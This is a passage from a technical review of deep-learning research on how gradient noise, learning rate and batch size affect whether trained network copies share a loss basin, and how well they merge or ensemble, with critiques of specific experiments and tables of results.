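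Stronger noise therefore delayed the point at which a run settled into a basin. The experiment doesn't show whether a run crossed a ridge or moved on before the ridge had formed. Both are possible in Yang and colleagues' model, in which one valley splits into a sharp and a flat branch during training and the ridge between them grows. In simulations that started half the runs on each side, stronger noise delayed the last crossing and sent more runs to the flat branch, although both branches were equally deep.

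This picture fits the branching experiments, in which copies of a ResNet-20 no longer separated if they branched after about 3% of training. It also fits the escape formulas, because early in training the ridges are low and the loss is still high, which keeps the noise high. But Yang and colleagues judged sameness by shared mistakes, not by the loss on the straight line between two networks, and their networks were small.

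### Curvature as a barrier

Separately trained networks are usually joined by curved paths on which the loss hardly rises, yet training runs don't seem to drift along them. One reason is that SGD's noise is very weak in flat directions, which is why Xie and colleagues ignore movement along such paths. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) proposes that the noise also pushes runs back.

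Their model has two weights, a fast one x and a slow one y, and a loss of ½c(y)x². The loss is zero everywhere along the line x = 0, but the curvature c across the line varies with y. Noise at temperature τ makes x jitter with a variance of τ/c(y). The force on y is −½c′(y)x², where c′ is the slope of c. If x moves much faster than y, one can replace x² with its average:

average force on y = −½c′(y) · τ/c(y)

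A loss of (τ/2) · log c(y) would produce the same force, so the noise pushes y towards places where the valley is wider. The paper prints this effective loss as τ log c(y), but the factor of ½ follows from its own loss function and agrees with the log-determinant term in the free-energy formula. Di Carlo and colleagues call the force entropic because it comes from the width of the valley, not from the height of the loss.

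A tenfold rise in curvature in one direction makes a location only about three times less likely. If the curvature doubles in 100 directions, the location becomes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less likely. These odds do not depend on the temperature. More noise makes a loss barrier easier to cross, but not an entropic one, because the force pushing the network back grows with the noise.

The model assumes equal noise in both directions. If the noise in x instead has a variance of c(y)/B, as in Xie and colleagues' approximation, then x has a constant variance of η/(2B) and the effective loss is (η/(4B)) · c(y), which is Jastrzębski and colleagues' expression for the average loss above a minimum. The run still drifts towards lower curvature at a speed proportional to η/B, but there is almost no noise along y to move it back towards higher curvature.

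#### Testing the push on real networks

Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of a Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and connected pairs of them using Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian rose sharply as the path left either end, and for the one path where they estimated more of the spectrum, all of it shifted upwards. The loss levelled off after the first stretch of the path while the curvature kept climbing, so the lower loss does not fully explain the rise in curvature.

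They then placed a network partway along a path and let SGD move it. Ordinary SGD soon left the path, so they moved the network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Moving it back after every step would have removed the effect, because the jitter across the path would never have had time to build up.

At B = 16 and η = 0.02, the network drifted back to the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way, and it took longer when it started deeper inside. Smaller batches and higher learning rates sped up the return, even when Di Carlo and colleagues plotted it against steps times η to correct for the longer steps. The drift was stronger with momentum and with Adam.

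This is good evidence that noise produces a force along a path of nearly constant loss, and that the force grows with η/B. The match with the model is only qualitative. If the drift speed is proportional to η/B, the return time should be proportional to B, but it appeared to grow exponentially.

The test also used a noise ratio about 200 times higher than at the end of the original runs, which finished with a learning rate of 0.00016, a batch size of 256 and momentum of 0.9. The same rise in curvature would therefore push the network far more weakly over the last tenth of training.

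In a separate experiment, the group branched a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at different epochs and measured both the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue on the straight line between the finished copies. The loss barrier fell quickly as they branched later. The bump in curvature also shrank but persisted at later branching epochs, so copies that were already linearly connected still had a sharper region between them. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 gave a similar result.

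Di Carlo and colleagues infer that the loss decides early on which region a run enters, and that entropic forces matter more for where it settles within that region. If so, two copies could share a basin in the linear sense while noise keeps them in separate parts of it. But they didn't run SGD along these straight lines to test whether the smaller bumps there push the copies apart, or count how often an unconstrained run crosses such a bump.

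The paths may not be typical, because many low-loss paths join any two networks and the search method finds only some of them. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that curvature rose along both the curved paths and the straight lines, which they found in different ways. All their networks were small image classifiers.

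## 2023 to 2025: barriers measured across learning rates and batch sizes

Claim (b) is that the noise level decides whether copies of one network end in the same basin. Testing this means training pairs of copies from the same weights at several learning rates and batch sizes and measuring the barrier between each pair. Frankle and colleagues tried a lower learning rate and a warmup on some of their networks, but did not vary the learning rate and batch size systematically. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) varied the training recipe for very small networks, and Hepburn and colleagues later did so for larger networks whose copies trained on different data.

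### Adding one ingredient at a time

Altıntaş and colleagues began with logistic regression, a linear classifier without hidden layers, and added complications until the copies separated. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so the loss at any point between two solutions can't exceed the weighted average of their losses, and no barrier can form. They then tested networks of several linear layers with no activation function. These networks can only compute what logistic regression computes, but their output depends on products of weights, so the loss is no longer convex and barriers can appear.

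The two networks in each pair trained on MNIST for 200 epochs with different data orders. A pair counted as connected if the error rate, measured at 11 points on the line between the networks, rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table gives the test error barrier in percentage points.

| Layers | Batch size | SGD, η = 0.1 | SGD, η = 0.01 | Adam, η = 0.005 | Adam, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
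| 1 | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 47.74 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1,024 | unstable | 0.06 | 68.22 | 73.78 |

With SGD the copies stayed connected at every depth where training was stable, but with Adam they separated as the networks got deeper. The learning rate had its clearest effect in the four-layer network, where cutting it from 0.005 to 0.001 removed a barrier of almost 48 points. At eight layers the same cut made no difference.

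The table gives little evidence about the effect of batch size. Its largest effect is the drop from 1.30 to 0.11 for two layers with Adam, and both values are below the cutoff. A batch of 30,000 is also half of MNIST's training set, so those runs made only 400 updates, compared with about 11,700 at a batch size of 1,024. In an appendix, Altıntaş and colleagues write that varying the batch size had no significant impact on their results. Kwok and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that larger batches make training more stable, and Hepburn and colleagues cite it similarly.

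Warmup had a much larger effect. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Adam at η = 0.005 gave a barrier of 2.86 points, and raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 epochs cut it to 0.23. If the rate is constant afterwards, this warmup lowers the sum of the learning rates by only 2.5%, so the smaller sum alone does not explain why the copies stayed together. The first few epochs must matter most, which agrees with the branching experiments.

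Warmup doesn't separate noise from step length, because a lower η reduces both. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warmup helped even when both copies saw identical batches, so warmup probably helps partly by making training amplify small differences less. Altıntaş and colleagues report that gradient clipping, which shortens only the longest steps, can preserve connectivity.

Two of their other comparisons changed the network and the data:

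- **Layer type.** They replaced the hidden layer with a locally connected one, in which each neuron sees a small patch of the image, and the copies stayed connected. A convolutional layer, which also makes all patches share the same weights, increased the barrier, as did an attention layer. They blame the weight sharing. The convolutional network was also the smallest, with 0.09 million weights against 0.48 million for the locally connected one. Size alone is an unlikely cause, though, because the fully connected equivalent has 25 million weights and shrinking it to 0.48 million did no harm.
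- **Dataset.** Barriers grew from MNIST to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. But here they divided the barrier by the networks' average test accuracy, which was 98% on MNIST and under 9% on TinyImageNet. A rise of 2 points counts as 0.02 on the first and at least 0.22 on the second, so some of the growth comes from the division.

### Copies trained on different halves of the data

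Hepburn and colleagues tested whether two copies of a network stay connected when trained on different data. They split a dataset at random into two halves with the same number of images per class, copied one untrained network, and trained each copy on its own half. Each half had 29,997 images for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. They reset the random number generator every epoch so that both copies saw the same sequence of labels but different images. They used Adam and usually ran each setting from five starting points.

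At a batch size of 32, copies with one hidden layer stayed connected, but deeper networks generally did not. The table shows how raising the batch size to 1,024 changed this for some of the networks. Its last two columns give the accuracy of the interpolated network minus the average accuracy of the copies, in percentage points.

| Network | Data | η | Barrier, B = 32 | Barrier, B = 1,024 | Accuracy change, B = 32 | Accuracy change, B = 1,024 |
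|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers | MNIST | 0.001 | 2.35 | 0.02 | −17.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 hidden layers, batch norm. | MNIST | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.17 | −78.9 | −5.1 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −43.3 | −1.2 |
| 1 hidden layer, batch norm. | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −16.2 | −2.8 |
| 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.01 | −16.2 | −2.9 |
| 3 hidden layers, batch norm. | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 1.09 | −18.2 | −5.3 |

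Hepburn and colleagues report both batch sizes in eleven settings. Accuracy improved with the larger batch in all eleven, but the loss barrier fell in only six and rose in four, including all three settings with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Their summary that larger batches lower or remove the barrier therefore holds for accuracy but not consistently for loss.

How they measure barriers may explain some of these rises. On some lines the loss dips below the endpoints and then climbs to a hump, and they measure the hump from the bottom of the dips. Suppose both endpoints have a loss of 3.0, the dips reach 1.5 and the hump reaches 2.5. The usual formula gives a barrier of zero, since no point on the line is above the endpoints, while theirs gives 1.0. They use their formula "when appropriate", so two barriers in the same row may have been calculated differently.

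The ResNet experiments at a batch size of 1,024 varied the learning rate and how the data was divided between two copies of the network. In the 20/80 split, one copy gets 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and the second copy gets the rest. The table lists the loss barriers.

| Network | Data | Equal split, η = 0.001 | Equal split, η = 0.0001 | 20/80 split, η = 0.001 | 20/80 split, η = 0.0001 |
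|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | MNIST | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.51 | 1.90 |
| ResNet-22 | MNIST | 2.33 | 0.00 | 2.85 | 1.53 |
| ResNet-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 3.86 | 1.80 |
| ResNet-22 | CIFAR-10 | 1.71 | 0.15 | 4.22 | 1.95 |

With an equal split, lowering the learning rate brought the barriers to zero or near zero. The deeper ResNet needed the lower rate even on MNIST, where its interpolated networks lost 54 points of accuracy at η = 0.001. The uneven split broke connectivity in every ResNet, but not in the fully connected networks or in VGG-11, whose barrier was 0.00 with either split. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections in ResNets preserve low-level detail that differs between the two halves, but they did not test this.

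The second column of barriers comes from copies with different batch orders. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, matching the order gave barriers of 0.10 and 0.14 instead of 0.12 and 0.15. Matching the order of the labels hardly changes the barrier once the images are different.

### When the loss barrier misses the damage

Hepburn and colleagues also trained networks on BigEarthNet, about 480,000 satellite image tiles recorded in 12 bands of the light spectrum. Each copy trained on images of the same places in a different band or combination of three bands, with η = 0.00001 and B = 256. The barriers were tiny, but the interpolated networks lost up to 15% in average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the correct labels. The drop was largest for single bands far apart in the spectrum and smaller for combinations that shared a band.

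This kind of damage may not show up in the loss, which depends on confidence as well as correctness. For example, on ten test images, each endpoint might give the true class a probability of 0.99 on eight images and 0.001 on the other two. Its accuracy is then 80% and its average loss is 1.39, nearly all of it from the two confident mistakes. A less confident network halfway between the endpoints might give the true class a probability of 0.6 on six images and 0.3 on the other four, where another class has a higher probability. Its accuracy is 20 points lower, at 60%, but its loss is also lower, at 0.79.

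Measuring the barrier on the training data can expose such a case. Hepburn and colleagues compared networks with three hidden layers that started from different weights and trained on the same half of CIFAR-10. The test loss was flat around the middle of the line between them. A barrier appeared at the same place on the training images, and accuracy dropped by about 80%. A near-zero barrier in test loss is therefore weak evidence of a shared basin when the networks have overfitted, and the change in accuracy should be reported with it.

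### Whether different data act like noise

Hepburn and colleagues explain their results with Smith and Le's noise scale g. They treat the difference between the two halves as extra gradient noise, which a larger batch or a smaller learning rate would reduce along with the ordinary noise.

This is doubtful, because a difference in the data doesn't average out. Let L be the loss over both halves together. At any given weights, the gradient on one half is ∇L + d and the gradient on the other is ∇L − d, where d depends on the split. Each minibatch adds a random error with variance σ²/B, so a larger batch shrinks this error but doesn't change d. If each copy uses its whole half as a batch, g is zero, but the copies still follow different gradients and can end up in different places.

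For random halves, d is itself a matter of chance, and one can estimate its size. With n images per half, it is typically about σ/√(2n) for a weight whose gradient varies by σ between examples. Over T updates of plain SGD, the random errors partly cancel and move the weight by about ησ√(T/B). The constant push d moves it by about ηTσ/√(2n). Dividing the second by the first gives

√(TB/(2n)) = √(E/2)

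where E is the number of epochs, because TB = En. The two effects are equal after 2 epochs, and after 50 epochs the push from d is five times as large, whatever the learning rate and batch size. The estimate treats d as constant and ignores the curvature of the loss, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that the copies separated mostly because they had different training sets, and less because of minibatch noise.

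Both effects are proportional to η/B when the number of epochs is fixed. The estimate therefore predicts what Hepburn and colleagues saw with an equal split, but for a different reason. A larger batch reduces the effect of d only because the copies have fewer updates in which to drift apart.

The uneven split is consistent with this view. It makes d large by design, and the ResNets still had barriers between 1.5 and 4.2 even at a batch size of 1,024. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered the barrier by only a quarter to a little over half.

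Another experiment in the study shows that barriers can change a lot while g stays the same. Hepburn and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with brightness values either centred around zero or scaled to between 0 and 1. With three hidden layers, η = 0.001 and B = 1,024, centred images gave a barrier of 1.01 and an accuracy loss of 2.9 points, while scaled images gave 2.60 and 14.9 points. Batch normalisation removed the difference. The scaled images were also harder to learn, at least for a network with one hidden layer, which reached about 60% training accuracy on them and 98% on the centred ones.

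Smith and Le derived g for plain SGD, so it also fits runs that used Adam poorly. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradients, that size falls as 1/√B along with the noise, so the random part of a step stays about as large as η at any batch size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the corresponding differential equations and found a square-root rule for scaling Adam's settings with the batch size. By that rule, raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 5.7, compared with about 33 according to g.

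### Less noise or less movement

Copies might also stay connected at large batch sizes and low learning rates because they don't move far. Hepburn and colleagues report that their ResNets and VGGs ended with a higher training loss in those settings. They interpret the differences in loss as a sign that the runs reached regions of different smoothness, but a run that had not finished training would also have a higher loss.

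They measured no curvature, so their experiments don't test claim (a), even though their practical recommendations sort batch sizes into "flat" and "sharp".

The number of updates probably varied a great deal between Hepburn and colleagues' settings, because the example commands in their published code train for a fixed number of epochs, such as 50 for a ResNet on MNIST and 500 for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Over 50 epochs, a ResNet trained on half of MNIST makes about 46,900 updates with a batch size of 32 and about 1,500 with a batch size of 1,024. Adam moves a weight by at most roughly η per update, so the total movement is at most about η times the number of updates. This limit is 47 at η = 0.001 and B = 32, and 0.15 at η = 0.0001 and B = 1,024. The second setting, where the limit is about 300 times lower, is also the most stable corner of the grid.

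When a sweep fixes the number of epochs, how far the weights can move in total rises and falls with the noise ratio g, so plotting barriers against g can't separate the effects of movement and noise.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, studied the straight line between the initial and final weights of a single run. They found that the distance between these weights did not reliably predict whether the line had a barrier.

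How far the weights move doesn't fully explain the barriers in Hepburn and colleagues' data either. They measured the angle between the weights of the two copies, which starts at zero because the copies start out identical. Some pairs of fully connected networks stayed connected even though the angle between them grew to nearly 90°, which requires both copies to move far relative to the size of their starting weights. Deeper ResNets and VGGs, by contrast, had barriers at angles where shallower ones had none.

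### A sweep that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use plain SGD, for which the noise scale is defined, and let both copies train on the same data in different orders. It would need to vary the noise ratio while keeping η times the number of updates constant, and to vary the dataset size N separately. These five settings would do this, with values chosen here for illustration:

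| Setting | η | B | N | Updates | η × updates | η/B | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 128 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 0.00078 | 39.0 |
| Large batch, same epochs | 0.1 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.00010 | 4.8 |
| Large batch, same updates | 0.1 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 0.00010 | 4.8 |
| Large batch, higher η | 0.8 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.00078 | 38.3 |
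| Half the data | 0.1 | 128 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 0.00078 | 19.4 |

If noise decides the basin, both runs with a large batch and η = 0.1 should have a low barrier. If movement decides it, the run with 5,000 updates should have a low barrier, and the run with 40,000 should have a barrier similar to the baseline's. The fourth setting tests the effect of step length, since each step is eight times as long as in the baseline but the noise ratio and total movement are the same. Halving the data changes g but not η/B, so it tests which is the better predictor.

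The runs would also have to be compared at equal training loss. The large-batch run with 40,000 updates passes over the data eight times as often as the baseline and will fit it more closely, and the smaller dataset is easier to fit. No choice of settings makes the updates, epochs and final loss all equal, but saving the copies at several points and plotting the barrier against training loss would allow the comparison.

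Several studies have controlled part of this:

- **Equal updates, outputs measured.** *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) trained a small network for 3,000 updates at η = 0.05, with batch sizes from 4 to 800. Each batch size had 20 runs from the same starting weights, which differed only in the order of the batches. The spread of the outputs between runs shrank steadily as the batch grew. This favours noise over movement, since η times the number of updates never changed. The network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and the study measured predictions instead of barriers.
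- **Equal updates, merging measured.** Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 200,000 when they varied the batch size for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Averaging two networks raised accuracy by about 1% at a batch size of 16 and by almost nothing at 256. The noisier copies merged better, but 200,000 updates are 64 epochs at the smaller batch size and 1,024 at the larger one.
- **Similar training loss.** Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that the average training loss ended near or below 0.15 in every setting. They found no relation between the barrier and the final training loss or test accuracy. However, their run with a larger batch also made fewer updates, and it gave no clear result on batch size.

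Hepburn and colleagues did not vary N on its own. Their two main datasets were similar in size, so their results provide no evidence for the N in g beyond what the batch size already explains. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) varied the amount of data separately for three sizes of ResNet, and the merged networks improved with more data. A larger N raises g, so one would expect the opposite if a higher g drove networks apart. However, more data also makes each network better before merging.

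Vlaar and Frankle also trained on less data, and found lower barriers when they moved individual blocks of the network from their initial to their final weights. This is consistent with an explanation based on the noise scale g, but they interpolated between the start and end of one run, not between two trained networks. A smaller dataset also means fewer updates when the number of epochs is fixed.

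## 2024 to 2026: merging and ensembling models from one basin or several

The barrier sweeps show when averaging the weights of two copies hurts performance. Claim (c) is the stronger claim that the noise level determines how similar the copies are and how much one gains by combining them. Networks can be combined by merging or by ensembling, which runs every network and averages their predictions or takes a majority vote. Ensembling works for networks from any basin, but running an ensemble of five takes five times as much compute as running one network.

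### When averaging two networks helps

Merging identical models gains nothing, even though the barrier between them is zero. If two models instead lie a distance d apart in a bowl where the test loss has constant curvature λ along the line between them, the loss at their midpoint is λd²/8 lower than the average of their losses. With λ = 4, this gain is 0.005 for models 0.1 apart and 0.02 for models 0.2 apart. The gain grows with distance only while both models are in the bowl. If a high enough ridge separates them, merging them raises the loss.

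*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of predictions. When M networks are close together in weight space, averaging their weights gives nearly the same predictions as an ensemble. The expected error of the averaged network is then roughly

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + a locality term

The variance measures how much a single network's predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how far two networks change together. The locality term grows with the squared distance between the networks and their average. For example, if two identical networks have a variance of 0.10, their covariance is also 0.10, and the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.10, the same as for one network. If the covariance is 0.04 instead, the terms add up to 0.07. Noise that pushes copies apart should lower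 the covariance and raise the locality term, so the best noise level should lie somewhere in the middle.

### The merging sweep

Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For CIFAR-100 they trained one network for 2,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, about ten times the standard length, and saved it every 20 epochs. They made two copies of each saved network and trained both for 30 more epochs with different random seeds while the learning rate decayed. Then they averaged the two copies' weights. The gain is the accuracy of the merged network minus that of a single copy.

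One ResNet-18 experiment varied both the learning rate η and the batch size B. As η rose, the gains fell at a batch size of 16 but rose at 128 and 256. The curves line up when plotted against the noise ratio η/(B(1 − μ)), where μ is the momentum. The gain increases with noise, peaks and then falls, so the small-batch runs were already past the peak while the large-batch runs had not reached it.

The group saw the same pattern with DenseNet-121 on TinyImageNet, using five batch sizes, four learning rates and 1,220 merged networks. Every run made the same number of updates, so η times the number of updates depended only on η. Two runs with the same noise ratio but batch sizes that differed fourfold therefore also differed fourfold in this total. If the total movement of the weights decided the gain, the curves should not line up when plotted against the noise ratio. Their alignment is better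 evidence for noise than the barrier sweeps, although the runs with larger batches also made more passes over the data.

Zhang and colleagues also changed one setting at a time. The table gives median gains in percentage points of accuracy.

| Setting changed | Data | Less noise | Gain | More noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Batch size | CIFAR-100 | 256 | almost none | 16 | 1.0 |
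| Momentum | CIFAR-100 | low or none | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Weight decay | TinyImageNet | other values | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.2 |

Single networks trained at the two learning rates in the first row had similar accuracy, about 75%, so the larger gain was not due to worse starting networks.

The noise ratio does not include weight decay, which acts through the size of the weights. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the length of the weight vector halves the gradient and also halves the angle a step of a given length covers, so the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. Weight decay keeps the weight vector short and the effective learning rate high, so two runs with the same noise ratio but different weight decay can merge differently. As this account predicts, weight decay made no clear difference in a fully connected network without normalisation.

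Without data augmentation, which also adds noise, merging failed on SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, although networks trained at a higher learning rate still merged better than those trained at a lower one.

In a small language experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple short stories, for 200,000 steps at a constant learning rate, then trained two copies for 20,000 more steps. They used AdamW, for which η/B is a less reliable measure of noise. Higher learning rates again made merging more effective. The strongest weight decay gave the largest improvement in loss but slowed training.

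#### The fall at high noise

The gain probably falls at high noise because training goes badly, rather than because the copies end in separate basins. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of the ResNet-18 in the plane through the shared network and its two copies. They found a broad, flat corridor between the copies at both low and high noise, with no ridge, but a better network between them only at the intermediate level. They also report that learning rates well above the best one made training unstable. Still, a few plots of one network can't rule out separate basins elsewhere.

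The networks trained at larger learning rates merged better, but their eight largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher, so they were in sharper minima. Flat minima therefore don't explain the gain either. This also counts against claim (a), though normalisation makes measured curvature depend on the size of the weights.

### Noise before and after the branch

Hepburn and colleagues found that more noise raised the barriers between copies, while Zhang and colleagues found that it made copies merge better. The two groups branched their networks at different points.

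| | Hepburn and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of separate training | Untrained network | Every 20 epochs of a long shared run |
| Length of separate training | The whole run | 20 or 30 epochs for image classifiers |
| Data for the two copies | Different halves | The same data, different seeds |
| Effect of more noise | Higher barriers | Larger gain up to a peak, then a smaller one |

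Noise before the branch acts on a single network, so it can only affect the region where the copies start. Noise after the branch differs between the copies and pushes them apart. If they branch early, when a small push is enough to send them to different basins, this noise can create a barrier between them. If they branch later, it spreads them out within one basin, and averaging them can then help.

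The first checkpoint in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs came after 20 epochs, or about 7,800 updates at a batch size of 128. In the original branching experiments, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was stable after 2,000 updates. The networks and datasets differ, but most of the later copies probably branched after the basin was settled. Zhang and colleagues also varied the branching time within a fixed training budget. Copies that branched early had a hill in the loss between them, while copies that branched later had a valley, where the average network is better than either copy.

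Their main sweeps can't show whether noise before or after the branch matters more, because the copies start their decay from the shared run's learning rate, and a higher rate increases both. In a comparison of schedules, the copies merged less well with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, than with a constant rate followed by a short decay. The difference was largest for late branches, when the cosine rate was already small. Since the cosine runs had high learning rates early on, early noise alone doesn't seem to be enough for good merging.

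*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* by Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) separates the two phases more cleanly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed initial learning rate, keeping the size of the weights constant. They then either continued from the same point at various small learning rates or averaged five checkpoints collected at the initial rate. The result depended on the initial rate:

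- **Low enough to converge.** Continuing at smaller rates led to nearly the same minimum, and averaging didn't improve accuracy.
- **Slightly too high to converge.** Every continuation reached about the same high accuracy, and the resulting networks were close together and linearly connected. Averaging checkpoints also worked well.
- **Higher still.** The continuations grew apart in accuracy and in angle, and eventually a barrier appeared in the training error between them. The barrier in test error mostly stayed low.

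The noise level before the branch can determine whether the later solutions share a good basin, and only a narrow range of initial learning rates worked well. The continuations differed in learning rate as well as position, so they were not copies in the usual sense. The experiments varied only the learning rate, which leaves open whether the effect came from gradient noise or step length.

Averaging checkpoints from a single run follows a similar pattern in language models. Sanyal, Neerkaje and Kaddour (2023), in *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, trained models with 125 to 770 million weights and found that averaging helped more at high learning rates, and more again when the checkpoints were further apart in training. Part of such a gain comes from cancelling the noise left in each checkpoint, which is different from combining two networks that have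 finished training. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they averaged the last checkpoints of each copy before merging the two results. The gain from merging was smaller, and the final accuracy was about the same.

### Fine-tuned models

Most practical merging combines models that started from the same pretrained model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this shared starting point the most important factor in connectivity and links higher barriers to less successful merging. However, low barriers alone do not predict how large the gain from merging will be.

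Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on satellite photographs, training three copies at each of several learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The accuracy gain from merging pairs rose almost linearly with the learning rate (a correlation of 0.98) and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the best merged model came from a rate of 0.00003. The single models were worst at the highest rate, and the larger gain from merging didn't make up for that. The gain is the merged model's accuracy minus that of the single models, so it can rise because the single models got worse.

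Copies of a model that learn different tasks move apart even without noise. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* fine-tuned image models on separate classification tasks and merged between 6 and 12 of them. The merged models were better with larger batches and worse with higher learning rates. With ResNet-18, every merged model collapsed at a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the lowest rate tested. In the paper's theory, a penalty for instability grows with the square of the learning rate and with the number of steps, but longer training also reduces each model's error, so an intermediate amount of training is best.

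This looks like the opposite of the result for copies trained on one task. In the error formula above, models trained on different tasks probably have little covariance to remove, so extra distance mostly adds to the locality term, and the best noise level should be lower. But Zhang and colleagues found that merging two CLIP models trained on different tasks worked better as the learning rate rose to 0.00003, and then worse. Pairs trained at similar rates also merged better than pairs trained at different rates. The two studies differ in the number of tasks and in the models, so neither trend in the learning rate holds in general.

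Longer fine-tuning also raises the barrier. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found this in language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The barrier stayed below 0.35 even in heavily overfitted models. The paper infers that LoRA keeps the models in the pretrained basin, and that noise specific to each model limits merging more than a ridge between them does. A barrier of 0.35 is not near zero by the usual standard, so this is a looser use of "basin".

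### Shared mistakes

Claim (c) also concerns similarity. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the two copies' internal signals became less alike and the gain from merging grew as the learning rate rose. Hepburn and colleagues found that the angle and distance between two copies' weights were similar for small batches with small learning rates and for large batches with large learning rates. Both results are consistent with η/B controlling how far copies drift apart, although Hepburn and colleagues used Adam rather than SGD.

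They also tested whether networks from one basin make the same mistakes, by comparing ensembles of connected networks with ensembles of networks trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of numbers give the share of pairwise comparisons in which both networks gave the same wrong answer.

| Network | Same wrong answer, connected | Same wrong answer, different seeds | Majority-vote accuracy, connected | Majority-vote accuracy, different seeds |
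|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| VGG-11 | 0.196 | 0.112 | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| One hidden layer | 0.245 | 0.185 | 50.4% | 52.1% |

When two connected ResNet-22s were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 81% of the time, compared with 56% for networks from different seeds. An ensemble corrects a mistake only if enough of its members don't share it, which explains why the connected ensembles did worse.

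The comparison probably exaggerates how much worse ensembles do when their members stay in one basin. Hepburn and colleagues built the connected ensembles from interpolated networks, which lie on the line between two trained copies, so the members could not differ much. They also trained each network on only half of CIFAR-10, which lowered the accuracy of both kinds of ensemble.

The fully connected networks show that distance in weight space is a poor guide to shared mistakes. Two networks' weights were nearly at right angles whether the pair was connected or came from different seeds, yet connected pairs made the same errors more often. The gap in ensemble accuracy was only 1.7 points, though. Hepburn and colleagues also counted a pair as connected if the interpolated network lost up to 6 points of accuracy, compared with 2 points in the original branching experiments.

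### Ensembles within one basin

*How Good is a Single Basin?* by Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) makes a fairer comparison. They trained ensembles of five networks on the full datasets, with the same training budget for each type of ensemble. One type used five networks started from different random weights. Another trained one network for 10 to 40 epochs, then trained five copies of it with different batch orders. A third used five widely spaced checkpoints from one long run at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The table gives test accuracy for a wide version of ResNet-20.

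| Data | Average single network | Five random starts | Five branches | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 55.4% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble from a single basin did almost as well as one from five. On the harder datasets, the branched ensembles gave about half the improvement of ensembles from separate basins.

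Lion and colleagues also averaged the weights of each set in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the accuracy of the five random starts by 68 points, while the branches gained 0.9 points over their members and the checkpoints gained 3.3. The checkpoints gained the most from averaging but made the weakest ensemble. Their learning rate never decayed to zero, so averaging probably removed noise that the branches had already lost. A large gain from merging therefore doesn't mean that the networks have learned different things.

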